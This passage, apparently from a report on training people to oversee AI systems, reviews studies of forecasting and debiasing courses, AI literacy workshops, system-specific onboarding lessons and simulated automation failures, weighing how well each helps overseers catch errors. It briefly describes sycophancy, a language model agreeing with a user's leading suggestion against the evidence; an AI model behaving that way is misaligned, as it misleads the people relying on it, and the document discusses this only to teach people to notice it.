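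People with probability training scored better than the untrained group in all four years, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. These gains are modest. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that happened would have needed to say about 71.5% to improve her score by 10%. But the training was very short, and the advantage lasted through a nine-month tournament. Taking part in an earlier year did not significantly improve accuracy on its own.

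The kind of improvement matters more here than its size. Mellers et al. (2014) found that probability training improved both calibration and resolution. Resolution is how much higher the probabilities are that people give to events that go on to happen than to events that don't. It resembles an overseer's sensitivity, and a course that only made people more cautious would probably not improve it. General training can therefore do more than the course in suspicion that critics describe.

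It is less clear which part of the training helped. In the first year, some volunteers instead learned to question assumptions and think through best and worst cases, much as intelligence analysts already did, and they improved by 11%. That might mean that several kinds of reasoning lesson work, or that any lesson makes people take the task more seriously than no lesson at all. In the last year, trained volunteers could tick a box to show which principle they had used for a forecast. Forecasts based on comparison with similar past events were more accurate than average. The best forecasters knew more about geopolitics, but using principles from a short module on politics had no such link with accuracy, so a few lessons on a subject don't replace expertise in it.

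The transfer was fairly near, since the training taught people how to forecast and the test was forecasting, though the questions changed each year. Volunteers could choose their questions, look things up and revise their answers over weeks. The analysis also left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer, so it describes people willing to put in some work. An overseer who sees hundreds of outputs a day, most of them right, has less time for each and can't skip the hard ones. The lesson on base rates could still help her interpret a doubtful flag.

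### One-session training against bias

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether a single session could reduce six biases that affect intelligence analysts. In two experiments, they randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. Both taught people to recognise three of the biases and suggested ways to avoid them. When game players made biased decisions while searching for a missing neighbour or investigating a crime, they also received feedback on how biased they had been and got more practice. Everyone took a bias test before and immediately after the session, and 196 people in the first experiment and 192 in the second took another test two or three months later.

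| | Reduction just after the session | Reduction 2–3 months later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. The comparison between the game and the video doesn't have this problem, because both groups took the same tests. That comparison suggests that practice and personal feedback helped, though players also spent twice as long in training.

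The video was better at teaching people to recognise and name biases. In the first experiment, viewers' average score on a test of that knowledge rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while players' rose from 36 to 59. But the game reduced bias in people's own judgements more than the video did. An organisation that compared the two using a quiz on the names of biases would have chosen the less effective training.

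The first game covered only three of the six forms of confirmation bias on the test. Players improved about as much on the forms it left out, and two months later they still did better on those than they had before training. This could be real transfer from the taught forms to the untaught ones, or it could be familiarity with the test, which would help with both. Any transfer was narrow, since players learned about confirmation bias and then answered written questions designed to measure it.

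Two of the biases resemble errors people make when overseeing AI. Someone who sees the AI's answer first may look mainly for evidence that supports it (confirmation bias) and may also give it too much weight because it came first (anchoring). The second game and video both reduced anchoring, and most of the effect remained after three months. But the test counted only biased answers, so it cannot show whether trained people would also give less weight to an AI's correct outputs.

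Sellier et al. (2019) tested whether training transfers to a less similar task. They had graduate students on professional courses play the game that targets confirmation bias, then measured its effect with a business case assigned in one of their classes. The students were not told that the case was related to the training. The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* explains that the case asks whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures. The story and the prize money make racing tempting, but according to the data, the engine will almost certainly fail. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

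The study had 290 participants, who played the game before or after solving the case, depending on the training timetable. Those who played first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, according to the abstract quoted in *Training to reduce cognitive biases* (Bownds, 2019). Their written answers also showed that they tested their hypotheses less one-sidedly, which apparently explained their better decisions. The training transferred further than in the laboratory, because the problem looked different, came up in ordinary coursework and carried no reminder of the lesson. However, the training and the case targeted the same bias, and the students had the relevant data in front of them.

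PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* argues that the result eases a common worry that such training will make people overcorrect. Its reasoning is that the training must have improved the students' judgement, because trained students chose the best solution more often. But the best solution was to hold back, so a course that made students more cautious about everything would have produced the same choice. The written answers are some evidence against that explanation, but a second case, in which the data supported racing, would have been a better test. PsyPost also notes that this is a single field experiment, which other researchers need to repeat in other domains.

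### Critical thinking about AI output

An overseer's task differs more from these courses than the racing case did. She judges many outputs, errors are rare, and often nothing indicates that a particular output needs more thought. Research on how people think while using AI at work is relevant, but much of it does not involve training.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools such as chatbots at work. The participants described 936 real tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each, for instance by checking the output against other sources. People who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those who had more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more.

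The survey doesn't show that a course should make workers trust AI less and themselves more, because nobody in it received any training and cause and effect could run in several directions. Someone may have checked an AI tool carefully for months, found it reliable, and then sensibly begun to check less. Someone who is confident about a task may know the subject well and question the output because of that knowledge, not the confidence. In that case, a course that raised a novice's confidence without adding to her knowledge wouldn't help her question the output. Lee and colleagues found some sign that knowledge matters, since participants mentioned difficulty improving the AI's answers in unfamiliar subjects as an obstacle to critical thinking.

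The survey also recorded people's own accounts of their thinking and did not measure whether they caught errors. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study who ran the wrong checks could honestly have reported thinking critically.

None of these studies taught people general reasoning and then measured how well they detected an AI system's errors. The forecasting and racing results make it plausible that such training would help a little, especially in doubtful cases where the overseer has already stopped to think. These results are not enough to estimate how many more errors she would catch or how many more correct outputs she would reject.

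*Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) comes closer to the task of overseeing AI, although its experiment prompted people to think critically during a decision rather than teaching them beforehand. Participants estimated house prices with help from an AI system that looked for missing information, unreliable steps and conflicts in their reasoning, then asked questions about them and suggested corrections. Compared with more usual forms of AI advice, this made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. It may also have made them more likely to ignore the AI when it was right, and they found the work more demanding.

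More suspicion could explain that pattern as easily as better judgement could. The prompts reduced over-reliance mostly among people who knew more about the housing market, were very familiar with AI or had more education. If teaching critical thinking works the same way, it will do less for the novices an organisation might hope to prepare with a general course alone than for overseers who already know the subject.

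## Teaching how AI systems work and fail in general

AI literacy is a compromise between general and system-specific training. A lesson on why chatbots invent references applies to a chatbot from any company, but it won't help anyone judge a witness or a business plan. AI literacy training relies on less transfer of skills than general reasoning training does, because the lesson and the job both involve AI, but on more than system-specific training does, because the overseer may have to recognise a failure in a product the teacher never mentioned. Lawmakers have taken up the idea, notably in the EU's AI Act, but few trials have tested whether it makes people better at catching errors.

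"AI in general" also includes systems that work and fail in different ways. The courses that researchers have tested recently deal mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A radiologist using a bleed detector doesn't need to write prompts or check for invented references. A new scanner matters more to her, and a course about chatbots may not mention it. Overseers will be applying what they learn to a more similar task if the course covers the kind of AI they will check.

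### What the courses teach

Courses on language models typically explain how these systems generate text, because this accounts for their best-known failure. A model produces a likely continuation of the text so far, which may be false. As Horowitz and Kahn (2023) point out in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a model may cite an article that doesn't exist and attribute it to a real author or journal. Courses also commonly cover sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. A doctor who types "this is probably calcium, isn't it?" may get a yes even if the scan shows something else. Courses may also warn about automation bias and teach verification habits, such as checking a claim against a source that doesn't depend on the AI.

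*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. They then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and revising the prompt. The workshop did not cover sycophancy, checking facts against outside sources, or deciding when not to use AI.

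Doctors in Pakistan took a much longer course, of 20 hours, before the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot.

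Much of this teaching prepares people to use AI rather than oversee it. Learning to write better prompts helps someone who wants an answer, but an overseer often receives outputs from prompts that someone else wrote. She also needs to know how often each failure happens, because a list of failures alone doesn't help her decide whether to check one output in five or one in 500.

### Doctors led astray after 20 hours of training

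Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors who had taken the 20-hour course to two groups of 22. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of the six cases, while the other group saw the original recommendations.

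Assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning behind each diagnosis. Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with the planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

These averages understate the harm each error did, because half of the second group's recommendations were unaltered. If those doctors did as well as the first group on the three unaltered cases, they put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the altered ones. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, so some may never have seen the bad advice. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, says about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

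The trial compared good advice with bad advice, and all 44 doctors had taken the course, so it could not measure the effect of the training. Twenty hours of AI literacy training was not enough to protect these doctors from bad advice, but untrained doctors might have done even worse. The diagnosis scores also cannot be used to tell whether the course changed how well the doctors could distinguish good advice from bad or only made them more suspicious.

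Other trials also lack an untrained group because they recruited only doctors with AI training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested the effect of access to a language model on 60 doctors, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a nudge against automation bias on 72. Researchers could add an untrained group without denying anyone the training by testing a random half of the doctors before they take it and the other half afterwards.

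### A workshop that changed what pupils did

Clerc and colleagues report results for 76 pupils in grades 8 and 9 who had attended the workshop two days earlier and a comparison group of 40 who had not. Each pupil worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. Only three of the six prompts contained all the information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this.

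| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| d′ for telling good prompts from vague ones | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils who had attended the workshop rejected more vague prompts, but not significantly more good ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was higher, but not statistically significantly so. Each pupil saw only three prompts of each kind, which makes d′ a noisy measure, so the workshop may have improved sensitivity by too little for a study of this size to detect.

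The pupils' judgments of the chatbot's answers provide better evidence. Both groups distinguished answers to good prompts from answers to vague ones, but the workshop group did so significantly more sharply, which greater suspicion alone would not explain. However, the analysis used prompt quality as a stand-in for answer quality. It also covered only the prompts that pupils had accepted, and the workshop had changed which prompts they accepted.

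Untrained pupils tended to give worse answers when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept it, but pupils who had attended the workshop did not, perhaps because they had learned what information a prompt needs. An overseer who wrongly rejects an output does less harm if her replacement is also good.

The school chose which classes attended by timetable rather than at random, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker than the rest, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. Pupils also took the test only two days after the workshop. Still, this is a positive result with a comparison group, and it deserves as much weight as the doctors' poor performance.

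Clerc and colleagues cite an earlier, contrary result from a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru. According to its title, a short AI literacy course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Clerc and colleagues include it among school studies that are often small, exploratory or without a comparison group. The two findings may be compatible, since pupils could learn to spot a vague question without getting better at spotting a wrong answer to a clear one.

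### People who already know about AI

Other researchers have measured what people already know about AI instead of teaching them. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They usually then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. An index of "AI background" combined a short quiz about AI with questions on familiarity and experience.

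People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. That chance peaked at 25% among people with more background, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On their account, beginners trust AI too much and experts have learned when to question it.

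The curve is weaker evidence for that account than it looks. It combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so the fall at the top could mean better judgement or just more reluctance to switch. Few people were near the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The published coefficients imply that the 16% is the curve's value at a perfect score on the index, which nobody achieved. At the highest scores in the sample, the curve gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

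One result does suggest that AI knowledge can improve sensitivity. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half the changes made by those with little AI background corrected a mistake rather than introducing one, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. But people came to the study with this background, so those with more of it may also have differed in other ways.

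In 2025, 236 cadets did the same task at West Point, the US Army's academy, where all students learn about AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier pictures, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public.

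The cadets' advantage over the public may come from West Point's teaching, but it may also come from their military training or their choice of a military career. They were also much better at the task itself, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. Their advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background. But AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice, which weakens the case that AI literacy explains the difference.

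Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials, which would mean the cadets were not simply more suspicious. But the comparison may be unsound. It was supposed to include only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, yet it includes 1,592 trials by the public. That is close to the total expected whether or not the AI contradicted them, since 702 people who each saw five easier pictures, with AI advice on about 45% of them, would produce about 1,580 trials. Many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may therefore have already been right and had no reason to switch.

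The cadets did pay attention to how reliable an adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they read that testing was still under way. Among the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Outside the experiment, paying attention to testing is sensible because it helps people decide which systems to rely on. But it couldn't help the cadets spot wrong recommendations, because the well-tested advisers were wrong just as often as the others.

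Experience with AI may also make people resist good advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who were wrong when the AI was right switched to its answer 47.1% of the time if they had experience with AI and 51.0% if they didn't. When the AI was wrong, written explanations misled 73.3% of inexperienced people. Bar charts misled experienced people most often, at 59.0%. Experienced people seem to have been warier mainly of wrong advice, but slightly warier of right advice too.

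*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found clearer signs of sensitivity. Students with more programming knowledge were better at accepting helpful recommendations and rejecting misleading ones (a correlation of 0.37, or about 14% of the variation between students). However, they seem to have judged the recommendations using their understanding of code, which in that task is closer to subject expertise than to AI literacy.

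### Literacy and self-assessment

If beginners do overestimate what they know about AI, a short course could make them too confident in their ability to catch errors. Horowitz and Kahn can't settle whether beginners overestimate their knowledge, because they inferred overconfidence from how often people switched and did not compare what people thought they knew about AI with what they actually knew.

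Clerc and colleagues asked pupils whether, for example, they knew ChatGPT's limits and found its answers reliable. The pupils' responses had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01), and neither did their responses to a questionnaire about how they monitored their own thinking (0.04). Pupils' views of AI changed very little after the workshop, although their behaviour changed. A school that relied on pupils' questionnaire responses would have missed most of the workshop's effect and could not have identified the pupils who needed more help.

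Scores on AI literacy scales can rise without much change on the items that matter to an overseer. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people learned about AI by playing the role of a language model in training. They scored higher than a control group on the whole scale (55.2 versus 51.4), with the largest gain in understanding data. But the groups did not differ significantly on the two items about AI persuasion, which was the subject of the study.

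The students in the 2025 study of reliance could partly recognise when they had relied on AI too much (automation bias). Their self-assessments correlated with their behaviour at 0.36. Self-assessment might help a teacher start a discussion, but this correlation is too weak for it to replace a test with planted errors. It is still unknown whether an AI literacy course brings people's confidence closer to their accuracy.

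### Knowing that a system errs and knowing where

AI literacy most likely falls short because people can know that a system makes mistakes without being able to identify them. Learning how often a system errs might change how often an overseer objects, but it won't improve her ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones (d′).

AI literacy can improve sensitivity when a type of failure has recognisable signs across systems. An overseer who knows that language models invent references can look up the references first. The French pupils' poor answers came from prompts with missing information, and the workshop had taught them to check whether a prompt matched the task.

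The doctors faced a harder problem. To recognize that a plausible diagnosis was wrong for a particular patient, they had to compare it with the patient's symptoms and use their medical knowledge, because knowing how a language model works doesn't reveal such an error. They had the medical knowledge, other sources to consult and an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. They had also learned to evaluate AI output critically, but that advice applies equally to every recommendation. They still had to work out which ones to check more closely, and a plausible error gave them little reason to suspect it.

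## Training on the particular system and task

System-specific training tries to teach overseers to tell which outputs to doubt, an ability the doctors lacked. Instructors can describe the cases a system handles badly, have trainees practise on examples with feedback, or make the system fail while trainees are using it. Researchers have tested each method, mostly on online workers who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. Some experiments found a benefit and others found none.

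### Describing where a system fails

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues gave people a card about an AI system that looks for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. The card listed the system's accuracy overall (78%) and on several kinds of picture, including those with more than five traffic lights (90%) and those with one to four (62%). Fifty people who were given the card then judged pictures with and without the system. They were right 77.2% of the time with it and 78.5% without it, so the system and the card together gave them no measurable benefit.

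Part of the problem may be that people couldn't use the most important fact on the card. To know that a blurred picture contained one to four traffic lights, they first had to find the traffic lights, which was what they wanted the system's help with. Describing a weakness to overseers helps only if they can recognise the affected cases before they know the answer.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested descriptions of an AI's behavior that made it obvious which cases they applied to. The study recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, classifying satellite images, and naming birds. In each task, a third of the people worked alone and a third saw answers from a mock AI. The rest saw the same answers, plus a note on the AI's accuracy whenever an item belonged to one of two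 groups that the AI handled badly. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary items, but on only 40% of items in one of these groups and 20% in the other.

With the notes, people judged reviews and birds significantly more accurately than people working alone. But they did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks than people who saw the AI's answers without notes, which is the comparison that tests the notes. On satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate alone, neither the AI nor the notes made a significant difference. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

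The notes clearly helped people identify two woodpecker species that the AI confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI at all, and the notes removed that harm. Apparently people could tell the woodpeckers apart once they knew not to trust the AI. The notes made no significant difference when people judged whether reviews were fake in the groups where the AI was weak, probably because people had no good way to judge a review for themselves. They could still have used the notes to reverse the AI's answers in the weaker group, which would have made them right 80% of the time, since a review is either fake or genuine.

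Cabrera and colleagues showed each note beside the item it applied to, so people didn't have to remember it. A course that taught the same facts beforehand might help them less.

### Tutorials built from a model's own behaviour

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used the same collection of hotel reviews to test lessons that people had to remember. They built the lessons from a simple statistical model that was 86% accurate and relied on individual words. For example, it had learned that fake reviews often contain "Chicago", perhaps because people who have only imagined a stay name the city instead of particular places in it. Some lessons were written guidelines about such patterns. In others, trainees judged ten reviews and, after each one, saw the right answer, with the words that most influenced the model highlighted in colour.

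The first experiment divided 480 online workers into six groups, five with different tutorials and one with none. Each person then judged 20 new reviews without help. All five tutorial groups were more accurate than the untrained group, but their accuracy reached only about 60%, and only two of the five differences were statistically significant. Examples chosen by an algorithm to cover the model's patterns worked no better than random ones. About 90% of the people who received both guidelines and the algorithm's examples called their tutorial useful, although their advantage over the untrained group was not statistically significant.

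Another 480 people took that combined tutorial, and most groups then received help while they judged the reviews. Coloured highlights on the important words raised accuracy to over 70%. But Lai and colleagues note that people in earlier work had done about as well with live help and hardly any tutorial.

These tutorials taught people to judge reviews as the model does, which is different from teaching them to oversee it. The model had classified all the example reviews correctly, so trainees never saw it make a mistake. An overseer who has learned a model's patterns may approve a wrong answer for the same reason the model gave it. Lai and colleagues did not test for this, but their interviews with 16 students suggest that people can absorb the patterns uncritically. Of the 12 who saw chosen examples, seven simply memorised words or matched patterns, and all 12 were confused about why the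 model associated those words with fake or genuine reviews.

### Turning regions of error into lessons

Mozannar and colleagues wanted to teach people when to rely on a system and when to ignore it. Their method searches past cases for regions, meaning groups of similar cases in which people would do better if they relied on the system more, or less, than they do now. For each region, the method compares the errors people currently make with those they would make by following a simple rule:

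G = Σ (current error − error under the rule)

The sum runs over all the cases in the region. Each error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the rule is either "use the AI here" or "ignore the AI here". The gain, G, is therefore the number of mistakes the rule would prevent.

Suppose a hospital applied this to its bleed detector (the numbers are invented). The hospital has several hundred past scans with confirmed diagnoses. For each scan, it knows whether the software was right, whether radiologists were right without it, and whether they followed the software's answer when they saw it. A computer model converts every scan into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scans end up close together.

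The 20 scans nearest to one scan of an 80-year-old mostly show chronic subdural bleeds. Radiologists using the software get 10 of these 20 wrong, because they often accept its "no bleed detected" result. Without the software, they get only three wrong, so the rule "ignore the AI here" has a gain of 10 − 3 = 7. The next 20 scans show fresh bleeds, which the software usually finds. Radiologists get one of these wrong with the software and would get two wrong if they ignored it. A region containing all 40 scans would have a gain of 11 − 5 = 6, so the search selects the region containing only the first 20.

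The search also excludes very small regions, very large regions, and regions whose cases call for different actions. After finding a region, it looks for another where people could still improve, assuming they will follow the rule in the first.

The overseer can't see an embedding, so she needs a description in words. A language model drafts one from captions for 15 cases inside the region and five outside it, perhaps "older patients". A program then finds the case outside the region that best fits the draft, such as an older patient with a fresh bleed, and the case inside that fits it worst. The language model uses both cases to write a better description, perhaps "older patients with a dark crescent just inside the skull".

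Each region becomes a short lesson. The trainee sees the system's answer to one case from the region, judges the case, then finds out whether she and the system were right. She reads the description and the rule, sees how accurate people and the system are in that region, and can look through more examples. At the end, she repeats any lesson whose case she got wrong.

In an earlier version of the method, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*) choose teaching examples one at a time, always taking the one that would prevent the most further error. They prove that this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the improvement from the best possible set of examples. The proof assumes that people apply each lesson to all sufficiently similar cases, and that the same action is best in all of them. Whether real trainees learn this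 way has to be tested by experiment.

### What the lessons achieved

In the 2021 experiment, 150 online workers answered questions about short passages of text and could hand any question to an AI. The AI was simulated, and was always right on some topics, such as soccer, and always wrong on others. Mozannar and colleagues had first examined one of the best real systems for this task, but found only a few small regions of error. This is a concern for the whole approach, because training can teach people little about a system whose errors are scattered.

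Fifty people took nine lessons and wrote down a rule after each. On a 15-question test that measured how much their answers overlapped with the correct ones, they scored 58.2 out of 100, compared with 57.6 for 50 people who had no lessons and 52.9 for 50 who learned from examples chosen and explained by another method. The group without lessons had an advantage because its members could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while those who took the lessons had to predict from the topic whether the AI would be right.

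The lessons had two opposite effects, which left the totals equal. On questions they chose to answer themselves, people with lessons scored 67.6 and those without scored 57.6. On questions handed to the AI, the scores were 50.7 for people with lessons and 57.8 for those without. The AI alone scored 46.7 on the test, so people with lessons chose which questions to hand over little better than at random.

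Half of the 50 trainees worked out the right rules, for example that the AI was good at questions about musicians. They scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. Understanding the lessons may have helped them, but they may also have been better at answering questions to begin with. Even they often failed to follow their own rules about when to use the AI.

In the 2023 version, trainees therefore received a written description of each region instead of working it out themselves. Mozannar and colleagues tested this version on the traffic-light pictures and on multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answered the exam questions with a one-sentence explanation for each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

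| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI, after practice and feedback only | 80.4 | not tested |
| People with AI and live advice on when to use it | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with AI, after lessons and with live advice | 79.9 | 73.7 |

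In the traffic light task, each group had 50 people, who judged 20 pictures per condition. The lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. People also used the AI's answer more often after the lessons (25.5% of the time, up from 16.5%). Using it more often at random would have barely changed accuracy, because people and the AI were about equally accurate. The lessons must have made people better either at choosing when to use the AI or at spotting traffic lights.

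The role of the descriptions is less certain. One group judged example pictures and learned whether they and the AI were right, but received no descriptions or rules. This group was 3.2 points more accurate than people without lessons, a difference that was not significant. Mozannar and colleagues infer that the full lessons did more than make people familiar with the task. But the two trained groups differed by only 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4, which could easily be chance. Practice with feedback may have produced much of the benefit.

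A separate test of the region search gives another reason for doubt. Mozannar and colleagues simulated an AI and a person with known strong and weak regions, then checked whether the search recovered those regions. The match scored 0.02 for the driving pictures and 0.17 for exam questions, on a scale where 0 is what random grouping would achieve and 1 is perfect.

The lessons had no effect on how people did on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people already had good reason to rely on the AI, which was much more accurate than they were, and that its explanations often revealed when it was unsure. Overseers of such a system may need training mostly in spotting errors that come with a confident explanation. The live advice did not help either. On its own, it appeared to lower accuracy on the exam questions by about five points, although this was not significant after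 correction for multiple comparisons.

### Letting the system fail during training

Trainees can also learn about failures by experiencing them unannounced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check the system. Half then trained with an aid that worked perfectly, and half with one that missed two of the ten faults.

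In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. Each group had only about a dozen people, but the difference is very large. The students who had experienced misses had also checked the system's readings more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute instead of 14. They may have done better because they had more evidence, rather than because they were quicker to suspect a fault.

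Their training did not protect them from a different failure. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of those who did had not checked all the relevant readings, but a fifth had checked every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong and followed it anyway.

Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment by Manzey's team in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people became more careful only about the function they had seen fail. A radiologist whose training includes the bleed detector's false flags but none of its misses might therefore examine flags more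 carefully but still trust the detector when it finds nothing.

A real failure can teach the same lesson. When the aid missed a second fault in the test, only 22% of the students who had received just the warning overlooked it. But training lets people experience their first failure without anyone getting hurt, which is also why pilots and plant operators practise failures in simulators.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Manzey and Raja Parasuraman, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. The experiments fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate". Experiencing misses sharply reduced one kind of error, but a warning alone did little to help students catch the first miss, and most students still accepted the false diagnosis in either case.

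### When the system changes

An update to the system can make a list of known errors out of date. It can also make the overseer less accurate, even if the system itself becomes more accurate, when the new version fails on cases where she has learned to trust it.

Suppose a system is wrong on all 200 cases of one type and right on the other 800 (these numbers are invented). Its overseer has learned this, so she judges the 200 herself, gets 180 right, and accepts the system's answers on the rest. Together they get 980 of 1,000 right. An update then raises the system's accuracy from 80% to 85%. It now makes only 50 errors on that type, but 100 new ones among the cases she doesn't check. If she carries on as before, she still gets 180 of the 200 right, but only 700 of the other 800, so the total falls from 980 to 880 even though the system has improved.

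In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, described in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), online workers made 150 decisions with an AI system's advice and learned from experience when it failed. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the system, which was 80% accurate, with a version that was 85% accurate. The workers and the system together then did better unless the new version introduced new kinds of error, in which case they did worse despite the better advice. Performance later settled, so people could relearn, but they made additional mistakes in the meantime.

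Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates for three high-stakes uses and found that retraining a model on more data could make it more accurate while introducing surprisingly many new errors. Developers can limit these errors by penalising the new version during training for mistakes that the old one did not make. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) explains that this usually means trading some accuracy for compatibility with the old version. It proposes adapting the trade-off to each user, which might help people avoid new errors in the kinds of case for which they rely on the system.

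A hospital that buys its software can rarely choose how the developer trains it, but it can ask for an updated list of weaknesses with every release, as Cabrera and colleagues recommend. Somebody has to test each new version to produce that list. Lessons in the style of Mozannar and colleagues would also need new regions. The hospital could reuse its records of how radiologists perform alone, but it would have to run the new software on the old scans and find out how radiologists respond to it. It would then have to pay to retrain staff with each release.

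System-specific training may still transfer to a changed system. The workers in the 2019 experiment learned from experience rather than a course, and the researchers designed the incompatible update to contain new errors, whereas real updates may leave many old weaknesses in place. Someone who has learned why a detector misses thin bleeds could also notice sooner when it stops missing them than someone who has only memorised a rule, but only a test on a changed system would show whether they do.

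### Cases with no agreed right answer

All of these methods need an answer key, which some kinds of work don't have. For example, a child-welfare worker who receives a report about a family has to decide whether to investigate. An AI system may give her a risk score based on administrative records. The score predicts a measurable outcome, which may not be the same as whether this family needs a visit, so nobody can simply mark her decision as right or wrong.

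*Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) proposes a different goal for training in such cases. Critical use means weighing an AI prediction against knowledge that the person has and the system lacks. For example, if the caller mentions that a grandmother has just moved in to look after the children, a worker who lowers her risk estimate for that reason is using the system critically, even if nobody ever learns whether she was right. Ignoring the score because she dislikes computers would not count as critical use.

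To test whether people can learn this, the researchers ran a randomised online experiment in which novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI system's help. The practice was quick and had no consequences for real families. It led the novices to disagree with the AI in patterns resembling those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they decided when to rely on the AI's prediction by using the story in each report, which the AI had no access to.

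This is encouraging evidence that practice can teach people to use information they have and the system lacks. But resembling experienced workers is a good result only if those workers disagree with the AI for good reasons. They may share a prejudice against certain families or a habit of investigating too often, and novices could learn these too. Without an answer key, an evaluator can't calculate hit and false-alarm rates. But she could ask an independent panel to judge the reasons people give, or vary a detail that should not matter, such as the family's neighbourhood, and see whether people's decisions change.

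### Learning on the job

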